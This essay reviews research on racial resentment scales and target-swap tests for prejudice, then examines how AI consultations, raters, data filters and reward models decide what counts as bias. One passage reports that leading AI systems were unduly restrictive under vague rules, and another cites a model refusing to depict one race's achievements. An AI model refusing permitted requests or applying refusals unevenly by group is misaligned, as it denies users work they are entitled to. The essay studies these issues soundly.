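By the 1970s, few white Americans would tell an interviewer that Black people were inferior, yet many opposed policies meant to reduce racial inequality. The psychologist David Sears and the political scientist Donald Kinder explained this by proposing a newer kind of prejudice, symbolic racism. Sears and Henry (2003) call it "racism" because they hypothesize that it includes an underlying prejudice against Black people, and "symbolic" because it is directed at Black people as an abstract group and because the theory traces it to moral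 values rather than self-interest.

Rabinowitz, Sears and colleagues (2009), in *Why Do White Americans Oppose Race-Targeted Policies*, measured it with four statements, which say roughly the following:

- Black people have recently had less than they deserve. (Disagreeing raises the score.)
- Irish, Italian and Jewish Americans overcame prejudice through work, and Black people should do likewise without special favours. (Agreeing raises the score.)
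- Black people would be as well off as white people if they made more effort. (Agreeing raises the score.)
- Slavery and discrimination have made it hard for Black people to escape poverty. (Disagreeing raises the score.)

Kinder and Lynn Sanders used the same statements in 1996 to measure what they called racial resentment, and researchers often treat the two scales as interchangeable.

Replication Index's *Racism decreased in the US but not for conservative Republicans* (2020) points out that many things besides racism can affect an answer to any one of these statements. Psychologists therefore check whether people's answers to several statements rise and fall together, which would suggest a common cause. Such a pattern makes racism a more likely cause, but something else that affects all the answers could also produce it.

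### Why the same score could mean two things

Sears and Kinder's main evidence is that the scale predicts white opposition to policies for Black people, usually better than older measures such as open dislike or a belief in genetic inferiority. In 2002, P. J. Henry and Sears removed every mention of government help or special treatment from the statements, and the answers still predicted opposition, which suggests that the statements are not just policy questions in disguise. Kinder and Tali Mendelberg also found that a belief in individual effort increased opposition to general programmes for the poor, but resentment did not.

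Paul Sniderman and Philip Tetlock objected in 1986 that researchers were attributing motives that could not be inferred from the answers. Someone who thinks anybody can succeed through hard work will say so about Black people too, and will get the same high score on the scale as someone who agrees out of contempt.

Defenders of the scale have usually replied by comparing people who hold similar principles. If those with higher scores are still more opposed to the policies, the defenders attribute the difference to prejudice. Feldman and Huddy (2005), in *Racial Resentment and White Opposition to Race-Conscious Programs*, doubt this method because surveys measure principles poorly. Their own measure of individualism had a reliability of only 0.41, meaning about 41 per cent of its variation reflected real differences between people.

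A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose that prejudice plays no part, and that resentment scores and opposition to a policy each have a correlation of 0.6 with individualism. They will then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other. A perfect measure of individualism would let a researcher remove this correlation completely. With a reliability of 0.41, the correlation that remains is

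(0.36 − 0.36 × 0.41) / (1 − 0.36 × 0.41) ≈ 0.25

The researcher could easily mistake this for the effect of prejudice.

### Asking the same question about someone else

Researchers can avoid measuring principles by randomly varying the group a question is about. Someone who applies a principle consistently should give the same answer for every group it applies to equally.

In 1991, Sniderman, Tetlock and two colleagues reported an experiment of this kind from a survey of white Americans. Interviewers described a laid-off worker and asked how much help the government should give the worker during the job search. The worker's race and record of dependability varied at random. Conservatives were no more likely to refuse help when the worker was Black and undependable, though one would expect them to be if their values were mixed with prejudice. If anything, they were more generous to a dependable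 Black worker than to a white one.

Yet conservatives in the same survey were more likely to agree that Black people in general were lazy and irresponsible. Someone can think badly of a group and still treat a reliable member as an exception. Symbolic racism is supposed to concern Black people as an abstract group, so an experiment about one worker tests it imperfectly.

Riley Carney and Ryan Enos replaced Black people in the racial resentment scale with groups such as Albanians, or simply "Some Whites", and found no overall difference in the answers, according to Vanderbilt Political Review's *Can We Measure Racial Resentment*. Many conservatives answered much as they had about Black people. In *Conservatism, Just World Belief, and Racism*, Enos (2017) argued that the attitudes these scales measure do not match the usual scholarly interpretation. They may instead measure belief in a just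 world, where people generally get what they deserve.

This is good evidence that a high score does not require any special hostility to Black people, but weaker evidence that high scorers have none. Someone who thinks Albanians only need to try harder may know nothing about Albanians, whereas most Americans who say this about Black people have heard of slavery and segregation. The two answers could match even though the second involves dismissing a history the person knows.

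Feldman and Huddy varied the group in a policy question. In 2000 and 2001, they asked 760 white residents of New York State whether they favoured special college scholarships for students in the top 15 per cent of their school class. Each person heard one of eight versions of the question.

| Students who would receive the scholarships | No race mentioned | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-class | 75% | 63.7% | 44.7% |
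| Poor | Just over 80% | 83.8% | 64.0% |
| Class not mentioned | Not asked | 61.2% | 66.2% |

When the question left out class, people were about equally willing to support students of either race. When it specified class, support was 19 or 20 points lower for Black students. Feldman and Huddy suggest that people who heard "white" may have pictured middle-class students, while those who heard "black" pictured poor ones. A researcher who varied only race would have missed the bias.

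The versions that didn't mention race help separate prejudice from a principled objection to awarding scholarships by race. Someone with that objection should oppose a scholarship for white students just as firmly as one for Black students. When the scholarship was for middle-class students, specifying that they were white lowered support by about 11 points, and specifying that they were Black lowered it by about 30. A consistent objection to racial targeting could explain an 11-point drop for both groups, but not the further 19 points for Black students. Only about 95 people heard each version, so these differences are uncertain by 13 or 14 points.

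Resentment scores also predicted support differently among liberals and conservatives. Among liberals, predicted support for scholarships for Black students fell from over 90 per cent at the lowest scores to almost 10 per cent at the highest, while support for white students hardly changed. Among conservatives, higher scores were associated with less support for poor students of both races and for middle-class white students. Whatever their score, conservatives tended to oppose scholarships for middle-class Black students.

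A high score therefore seems to be a better sign of prejudice in a liberal than in a conservative. But conservatives were also less willing to support Black students than white students of the same class, so the scale's failure to identify which conservatives were biased doesn't show that none were.

Feldman and Huddy also did not establish that conservatives' scores reflected principle. The scores were no more closely related to individualism or support for limited government among conservatives than among liberals. This could be because the survey measured some of those principles badly, or because the scores reflect another belief, such as opposition to any programme based on race. The conservative results come from only 165 people spread across four versions of the question.

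### The defenders' reply and later work

Rabinowitz and colleagues answered the critics with two national surveys and an experiment. In the surveys, of 569 and 708 white Americans, the scale predicted opposition to policies for Black people even among people with similar views on equality, the size of government and political ideology. It predicted views on programmes that help people of any race, such as food stamps, less strongly. The researchers measured each principle with several questions, which makes the measures more reliable. But they did not control for individualism, the principle that most resembles the statements in the scale.

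College students in the experiment gave their opinions on a policy that would benefit either Black people or women. Their scores on the scale predicted their opinions only when the beneficiaries were Black. This counts against the idea that the scale measures only dislike of government help. It does not fully answer Feldman and Huddy, who would expect the same result from a mostly liberal group, as many groups of students are.

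Later studies still disagree about what the answers mean. Enders (2019), in *A Matter of Principle*, concluded that the overlap between resentment and conservatism has little to do with ideological principles. If so, a designer shouldn't assume that high-scoring conservatives are applying a principle just because they call themselves conservative. Roos, Hughes and Reichelmann (2019), in *A Puzzle of Racial Attitudes*, questioned the claim that the scale measures only opinions about policy. DeSante and Smith, in *Less is More*, suggest that younger white Americans may relate to the usual questions differently from their elders, so the same score could mean different things in different generations.

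Neblo (2008) argues plausibly in *Three-Fifths a Racist* that the long stalemate persists because both sides assume the same motives drive everyone. Neblo asked adults in the Chicago area 106 questions about race and grouped the 237 white participants with complete answers by their overall pattern of responses. Five types emerged, including 113 "racial progressives" (the largest group), 35 "principled conservatives" and 22 "open racists", who said, for example, that they would be upset if a Black family moved in next door. Neblo concluded that each theory was right about some people. The participants were not a random sample, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

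### Working through a target-swap test

A developer could use the same method when eliciting preferences. In a target-swap test, the developer asks the same question about different groups to see whether the answer depends on the group.

Suppose that 2,000 people say whether a city should ban a religious group from holding street marches. A random half answer about group A, and 60 per cent of them support a ban. The other half answer about group B, and 42 per cent support one. The gap is 18 points, with a margin of error of

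1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/1,000 + 0.42 × 0.58/1,000) ≈ 0.043

or about 4 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The group affects some people's answers.

Each person answered about only one group, so very different populations would produce the same percentages. The results therefore don't show that 18 per cent of people treat the groups differently and the rest are consistent.

| What people would support if asked about both groups | Population 1 | Population 2 |
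|---|---|---|
| Banning both groups' marches | 42% | 2% |
| Banning only A's marches | 18% | 58% |
| Banning only B's marches | 0% | 40% |
| Banning neither group's marches | 40% | 0% |
| **Total who would ban A's marches** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Total who would ban B's marches** | **42%** | **42%** |

In the second population, 98 per cent of people treat the groups differently, but most of their differences cancel out. This population is unrealistic, but it shows that 18 per cent is only the minimum share of people whose answer depends on the group.

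Even in the first population, some of the 42 per cent who would ban both groups' marches may be prejudiced. Some may object to any march that blocks traffic, while others may despise both groups, or all religious minorities. The developer could estimate how many object to all marches by also asking about a group that few people dislike, such as a local choir. If only 15 per cent would ban the choir's march, most of the 42 per cent do not object to marches in general.

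The 18-point gap may also have innocent causes. If A's last three marches ended in violence and B's were peaceful, a person could apply the same rule to both and want to ban only A's. To test this, the developer could describe the two groups' marches as equally peaceful. If the gap then shrank to 5 points, most of it would seem to have come from beliefs about violence, although prejudice might have made people too ready to believe that A was violent.

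A gap can come from sympathy as well as hostility. The political scientist Jennifer Chudy, interviewed in *White racial sympathy* (Grossmann 2024), finds that many white Americans sympathise with Black Americans and that this sympathy affects their views on welfare and criminal justice. People might want to protect B's marches because B has suffered persecution. If 59 per cent supported a ban on marches by an unfamiliar group C, most of the gap would look like special sympathy for B, but if 43 per cent did, it would look more like hostility to A.

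People also disagree about whether fairness requires the same answer for each group. Kuhn and Osaki (2022, *When is Discrimination Unfair*) asked people to judge race-based hiring decisions and varied the races of those involved. Moderates and liberals took the victim's race into account. Someone who thinks a group with a long history of exclusion deserves extra protection would fail a target-swap test even though they were following a principle.

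### What a developer can do with a gap

A target-swap test shows more about a question or a population than about any individual. If a developer threw out every answer in favour of banning A's marches, up to 70 per cent of the discarded answers (42 of every 60) would come from people who would also ban B's. Some of those people might oppose street marches no matter who holds them, and their opinion deserves to be considered.

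The developer could instead adjust the total without accusing anyone of prejudice. If A and B were alike in every relevant respect, the system could use the average level of support, 51 per cent, for both groups. Agan and colleagues proposed a similar correction for social media rankings. But the developer would have to decide which respects are relevant, and the adjustment would remove only the difference between A and B, leaving any hostility that people felt towards both groups.

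Developers can run the same test on a reward model more easily than on people, because they can score the same pair of answers twice, changing only the name of the group. If the model gives a higher reward to a demeaning joke about group A than to the same joke about group B, it has learned to distinguish between the groups from something in the ratings. The scores would not show which labellers were responsible or why they chose as they did.

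A system learns even less from watching people when it can't change anything. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system which sees only a person's choices may be unable to tell whether that person is biased. Suppose an employee repeatedly chooses which of two managers to ask for help, and one of them solves 80 per cent of the problems they are brought. If the employee overlooks half of that manager's successes, the manager will seem to solve only 40 per cent, and the employee will choose exactly as a fair-minded person would if that were the true rate. The proof concerns a person who misperceives all outcomes in the same way, but the reasoning also applies to a bias against one manager.

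Biechy and colleagues show that a system can sometimes expose a bias by intervening. If it arranges a run of failures, an unbiased person will eventually try something else, whereas a person who discounts evidence against their existing beliefs will carry on. This test would not expose the employee, who notices every failure and overlooks only successes. So the developer has to guess the form of the bias before choosing a test.

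### Better evidence about one person

To learn about an individual, a researcher would need to ask the same person about several groups. White and Crandall did this with 126 people, who read hostile comments about Muslims and about politicians and rated how authentic the writers seemed. People more prejudiced against Muslims found the anti-Muslim comments more authentic, but they did not clearly differ from others in how they rated the comments about politicians. This is still a tendency across the sample, and any one person might have had another reason for a rating.

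People who see both versions of a question close together may also notice the swap and make their answers match. A researcher could spread many pairs of questions over several weeks and mix them with other subjects. Suppose that someone gives different answers to the two versions of eight questions, and is harsher towards A every time. If the differences were only careless mistakes, equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be

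(1/2)^8 ≈ 0.004

or about 1 in 250. That would be fairly strong evidence that the group matters to this person. But among 10,000 careless labellers with eight differences each, about 40 would show the same pattern by accident, so a developer should not use it to pick out prejudiced people automatically. The pattern also wouldn't show whether the person had a good reason for treating A differently.

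Neblo's approach adds the context that such a pattern lacks by considering a person's policy views alongside their stereotypes, factual beliefs and experiences. Neblo also interviewed the people who best fitted each type to check that the statistical groups made sense. An AI interviewer could make this cheaper, but would have to account for social cover.

It would be useful to ask the employee who disapproves of a gay manager about a heterosexual manager who lives with a partner outside marriage. If the employee's objection comes from a religious conviction about sexual conduct, it might well apply to both. An employee who objects only to the gay manager would need to explain the difference, and the explanation may be that their faith regards homosexuality as the more serious sin. An employee who objects to both managers is applying the conviction more consistently, but could still feel contempt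 for gay people.

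## Do the designers' politics decide where the line falls?

Surveys can't always show whether the employee's objection to a gay manager comes from principle or contempt, so whoever runs the system has to decide how to treat it. People, including designers, tend to judge what counts as prejudice by the norms of their own group. Two consultations on how AI should behave, one by Anthropic in 2023 and one by OpenAI in 2025, show which decisions the public made and which the designers kept.

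### What moderators removed before the vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had 1,002 Americans help write rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers turned the statements with the broadest support into a constitution and trained a model to follow it.

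Only 275 statements remained after moderation. The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, irrelevant statements, statements too badly phrased to understand, and "hateful or offensive" ones, though they rewrote some instead of deleting them. According to Anthropic's blog post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the criteria were set beforehand, but the Collective Intelligence Project applied them alone.

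The moderators therefore removed roughly 850 statements, and the published record doesn't show how many of them were hateful. Huang and colleagues don't break the total down by reason, and Polis's standard data files wouldn't either. The Computational Democracy Project's *Export*, which documents those files, lists a column for whether moderators allowed a statement, removed it or left it alone, but none for the reason. The moderators' politics hardly mattered if 800 of the statements were duplicates or gibberish, but could have mattered a great deal if 200 were opinions they found offensive.

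One of the removed statements would have kept AI away from people with a criminal record. Some readers would call that prejudice and others a sensible precaution. Anthropic includes it among the project's judgment calls and accepts that reasonable people could disagree, but does not give the reason for removing it.

Evidence from other consultations suggests that moderators mostly remove statements that few people would miss. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 Polis conversations. In the 112 that could be classified by type, organisers rejected about 45 per cent of the statements participants submitted. Rejected statements that had already collected at least ten votes had drawn about 9 points less agreement than similar statements in the same conversation, mainly because more people had passed on them. They had not drawn clearly more disagreement, which suggests that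 they were more often confusing or dull than outrageous. However, this comparison probably leaves out the most offensive statements, because a statement that a moderator rejects immediately never collects ten votes.

Moderation rules also differ between organisers. Under the protocol in the University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation*, moderators reject factual claims they can't easily verify. They would probably reject the researcher's unpopular claim, whether or not it was true.

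Anthropic's team also wrote 21 "seed" statements to start the conversation, seven of them inspired by the company's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues think these made little difference to the result, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. The published votes give some reason to doubt this. Three of the seeds drew more than 900 votes each, while the average statement drew about 140. For balance, the team had included one seed that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, but 953 people voted on the first and only 131 on the second.

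### A score that rewards agreement

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns, and found two. The score for a statement s is the product of the agreement rates in all the groups:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. If both groups agree at the same rate, at least √0.723, or about 85 per cent, of each must agree. A view that 95 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other support scores only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, so the researchers would drop it. The calculation is the same whether the view is opposition to police cuts or contempt for a minority.

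The size of each group does not affect the score. If the first group contains 90 per cent of the participants, overall support for the view is 87.5 per cent, but the view still scores 0.19. This protects a small group from rules it strongly opposes, but it would also let a small group of bigots block a rule against discrimination.

The table applies the formula to some of the published votes.

| Statement, in brief | First group agrees | Second group agrees | Score | Result |
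|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't say racist or sexist things | 89% | 86% | 0.76 | Kept |
| Always reflect both sides of the political spectrum | 85% | 86% | 0.73 | Kept |
| Take care to balance both sides on controversial political issues | 81% | 80% | 0.64 | Dropped |
| Protect free speech, even when the content may be harmful | 75% | 70% | 0.53 | Dropped |
| Support democracy | 67% | 65% | 0.44 | Dropped |
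| Put the common good above individual rights | 57% | 62% | 0.35 | Dropped |
| Put individual liberty above collective welfare | 56% | 58% | 0.33 | Dropped |
| Prioritise the needs of marginalised communities | 53% | 59% | 0.31 | Dropped |
| Don't censor the AI at all | 41% | 39% | 0.16 | Dropped |

The dropped statements in the table failed because they had only moderate support in both groups, and a "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree". None of them divided the groups sharply. Majorities in both groups supported each of the opposing seed statements about liberty and the common good. The score therefore excludes opinions with moderate majority support as well as divisive ones. It also depends on wording, since of two very similar statements about political balance, one was kept and the other was dropped.

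The researchers set the cutoff by matching Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too, because a constitution of similar length was more likely to work with their training method. But if Anthropic's constitution had been longer, more contested opinions would have entered the public's version.

The number of groups is another technical choice with political effects. With three groups and the same cutoff, a statement would need about 90 per cent support in each. Polis reports between two and five groups, and the number depends partly on the order in which votes arrive. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily right. If the software had found three groups, Anthropic's team would still have taken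 the top 95 ideas, but the ranking could have been different.

Requiring agreement is a fairly good way to stop one political side from imposing its rules on the other, and nobody has to decide which views are right. But it doesn't protect against prejudice that both sides share. If 90 per cent of each group in the gay man's town thought an AI should discourage homosexuality, the statement would score 0.81 and enter the constitution.

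In the American consultation, the public's rules seem to have reduced prejudice. Huang and colleagues found that a model trained on those rules showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution in all nine categories of a stereotype test, including race, religion and sexual orientation. The participants were not a perfect cross-section of the country, because the researchers balanced the sample by age, gender, income and region but not by race, and admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family.

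Some organisers prefer to keep disagreement visible. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) describes Recursive Public, a project led by the think tank Chatham House and the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan. The project's team worried that stressing consensus would hide the variety of opinion, so they grouped related statements into a diagram instead of extracting the popular ones. vTaiwan uses such statements to start in-person negotiations. The diagram preserves dissent, but a developer who wants a single set of rules would still have to choose among the opinions in it.

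### Where OpenAI overruled the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different method. About 1,000 people in 19 countries read requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

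The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company did not adopt two proposals that had considerable public support. LLMBase, a website about AI models, reports that OpenAI declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people because it feared that individuals would be targeted on a large scale. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product work. The company did relax another political rule. According to OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, the new wording allows political content about any party or politician for a broad audience, unless it exploits the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

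The refusal on tailored content was predictable. In February 2025, the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* had already listed a ban on targeted political manipulation among the Spec's highest-level rules, and OpenAI says public input is less likely to change rules at that level.

Neither refusal obviously favours the left or the right. In both cases the company learned what people wanted without acting on it, as the harm test allows. OpenAI points out that participants judged individual answers without considering wider effects such as mass persuasion, and that is a fair reason not to treat their rankings as final. But the company alone decided which harms justified overruling the participants. A ban on tailored messages could stop a propagandist, but it could also stop someone who opposes a war and wants help writing to the parents of conscripts.

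OpenAI also made choices before the public saw anything. Its researchers selected the requests and generated the answers, so participants could rank only the opinions those answers expressed, although they could describe others in writing. All participants had to read English. The company focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later work. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

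Companies can also move the line without consulting anyone. The Future of Free Speech, a research group, found in February 2024 that broad and vague rules made six leading AI systems unduly restrictive. By April 2025 it found that some models had become more open.

### Raters, filters and reward models

Replacing a company's rules with the public's doesn't necessarily change a model's politics. Anthropic trained two models with the same text, human ratings and method, changing only whether the written rules came from the company or the public. On opinion surveys, both models' answers were slightly closer to those of American liberals than conservatives. Most of this slight lean therefore probably came from something other than the rules.

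The politics of the people who label data may influence where the line falls. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked raters about their politics and their attitudes to race, then had them judge how toxic various posts were. More conservative raters were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic, but more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Raters with higher scores on a scale of racist beliefs showed the same pattern.

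A developer who hired mostly conservative raters would therefore let through more hostility to Black people and exclude more of what Black people write. Hiring mostly liberal raters would have the opposite effect, and might also exclude some blunt criticism of liberal policies. Either bias could arise without anyone intending it. InstructGPT's screening test, which favoured contractors who agreed with the researchers, could have made such a bias worse.

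Filters can remove a group's speech even without raters. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a large collection of web pages used to train language models. Its creators had deleted every page containing any word from a list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. The filter removed about 42 per cent of documents in African American English, compared with about 6 per cent in white American English. It also removed many pages that mentioned gay people, including some that were neither sexual nor offensive. A model trained on the remaining pages would have fewer examples of how gay people describe their own lives, and it needs those examples to help the gay man in the hostile town.

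Many developers have since replaced simple word lists with trained classifiers, which can use context to tell a medical article from pornography even if both use the same words. But a classifier learns which text to remove by training on examples labelled by people or other models, so the labels can reintroduce the biases that Sap and colleagues found.

Training a model to prefer true statements can affect its politics. Suyash Fulay and colleagues tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They trained reward models to give true statements higher scores than false ones, then had the models score pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap was wider in larger models. It was especially wide on climate, energy and labour unions, but small or reversed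 on taxes and the death penalty.

This doesn't prove that the left is more often correct. Many of the political statements expressed values, which facts can't show to be true or false. The models may have learned to associate accurate writing with left-leaning language, or the lean may have come from the underlying language models' training text. A developer who adopts accuracy as a minimum standard, as Kazeev and Phan propose, should check whether the reward model also favours one side on questions of value.

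A reward model's political lean need not carry over to the finished product. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test in which six models answered pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as one for an argument in favour of a policy and one for an argument against it. A Claude model graded whether the two answers were equally helpful. The lowest-scoring model was even-handed in 66 per cent of pairs and the highest-scoring in 97 per cent. This wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce political bias, although a model made by one of the companies being tested is not an ideal grader.

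### Where partisans agree

A moderator's politics would matter much less if political opponents usually agreed about which statements are hateful. In *Illusory Interparty Disagreement* (2024), Brittany Solomon and colleagues showed Democrats and Republicans hateful social media posts that varied in their targets and content, and asked which ones platforms should remove. The two parties made broadly similar choices, though they expected to disagree far more than they did.

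This result and Sap's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. People may disagree about how toxic a post is, or react differently to a dialect, and still agree that the worst posts should be removed. The participants judged posts that the researchers had already chosen as examples of hate speech, so the study mainly provides evidence about fairly clear cases. It doesn't show that Democrats and Republicans would agree about the employee who cites a religious conviction, or about the researcher's claim.

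The misperception could distort a consultation. A moderator who wrongly believes the other side wants to protect hate speech might distrust its milder opinions. Participants might also withhold an opinion because they expect moderators from the other side to misread it.

### A government draws the line

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes being historically and scientifically accurate and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

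Most people could accept both principles in the abstract, but the order applies them to only one side. It names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a dogma that models must not favour, and counts ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. It names no dogma of the right. The two principles can also conflict. Whether American institutions still disadvantage Black people is partly a factual question, and a truth-seeking model would have to report any good evidence that they do.

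One of the order's complaints is that a model refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced them for other races. This complaint meets a better standard because anyone can check for that kind of bias with a target-swap test, whatever they think of DEI.

Two years earlier, a participant in Anthropic's consultation had made a similar proposal, that AI should not be trained with the principles of DEI. Huang and colleagues list it among the statements they left out because overall agreement was low. Some people would call the proposal dissent from the prevailing opinion among AI developers, and others would call it a cover for prejudice. Huang and colleagues did not have to decide which it was in order to exclude it. The government later made a version of the proposal a condition of federal contracts.

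The White House's budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance relies heavily on documents from the seller, such as a description of the model and its rules of acceptable use, and on a channel for users to report answers that break the principles. The order itself lets companies meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results. These rules may put more pressure on companies to publish their judgments than to change them.

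The order covers only what the federal government buys. But companies may prefer to sell one model to everybody, so the order could also affect the models the public uses. A later president could forbid a different dogma instead of DEI, and companies would then have to adjust their models again.

### Checks on the people who choose

In 1994 the psychologist Philip Tetlock advised political psychologists to imagine that a study's political implications were reversed and ask whether they would still judge its methods the same way. Designers can apply this turnabout test to themselves. It resembles the target-swap test, but it examines the person who does the sorting instead of the people who answer the questions. A supporter of the federal order could ask whether they would accept one that named Christian nationalism as its only example of dogma. A moderator about to remove a harsh statement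 about immigrants could ask whether they would remove an equally harsh one about evangelical Christians.

The turnabout test works best when a case has an obvious mirror image, but people often disagree about whether two cases are equivalent. A moderator may believe that a harsh statement about immigrants is worse than its mirror image because immigrants are more vulnerable. The test can't show that this belief is wrong, but it makes the moderator state the reason, which others can then examine.

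Mixed panels don't depend on moderators being honest with themselves. Suppose a left-leaning moderator removes 60 per cent of borderline statements that offend the left and 20 per cent of those that offend the right, while a right-leaning moderator does the reverse. If they judge independently, the removal rates are as follows:

| Who decides | Statements that offend the left | Statements that offend the right |
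|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning moderator alone | 60% | 20% |
| Right-leaning moderator alone | 20% | 60% |
| One of each, and both must vote to remove | 12% | 12% |
| One of each, and either can remove | 68% | 68% |

Either kind of panel treats the two sides alike if the moderators are equally strict, but the organisers still have to choose between removing 12 per cent and 68 per cent. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022), a study of misleading posts on social media, explains why neither choice always protects minorities. A high threshold for removal helps a minority whose posts moderators are likely to delete, while a low one helps a minority that faces violence because of false claims about it. A politically balanced panel can also still share a prejudice, as a left-leaning and a right-leaning moderator from the gay man's town might.

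Publishing what moderators remove lets outsiders check their work. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, recommends releasing the full data, including removed statements, and telling participants in advance. The data would be more useful if moderators also recorded a reason for each removal. Gelauff notes that Polis doesn't log when organisers accept or reject statements, so nobody can reliably tell how long each one was visible. A removed statement may include details that identify its author, so organisers would need to delete these before publishing, and should probably say where they have done so.

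The Crowd Wisdom Project, whose moderation policy helped guide Anthropic's consultation, lets participants appeal, but its own moderation team makes the final decision. Gelauff points out that Polis does not notify participants when a moderator rejects their statement, so many would never know they had anything to appeal. People with stigmatised opinions may also be unwilling to draw attention to themselves by defending a statement that a moderator has called hateful.

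A random audit avoids this, because nobody has to come forward. Organisers could give an independent, politically mixed panel a random 100 of the roughly 850 statements removed from Anthropic's consultation. If the panel thought that 10 of them should have gone to a vote, the best estimate for all 850 would be about 85, give or take 50. The organisers could then review all the removed statements again and let participants vote on those that the first moderators had wrongly rejected.
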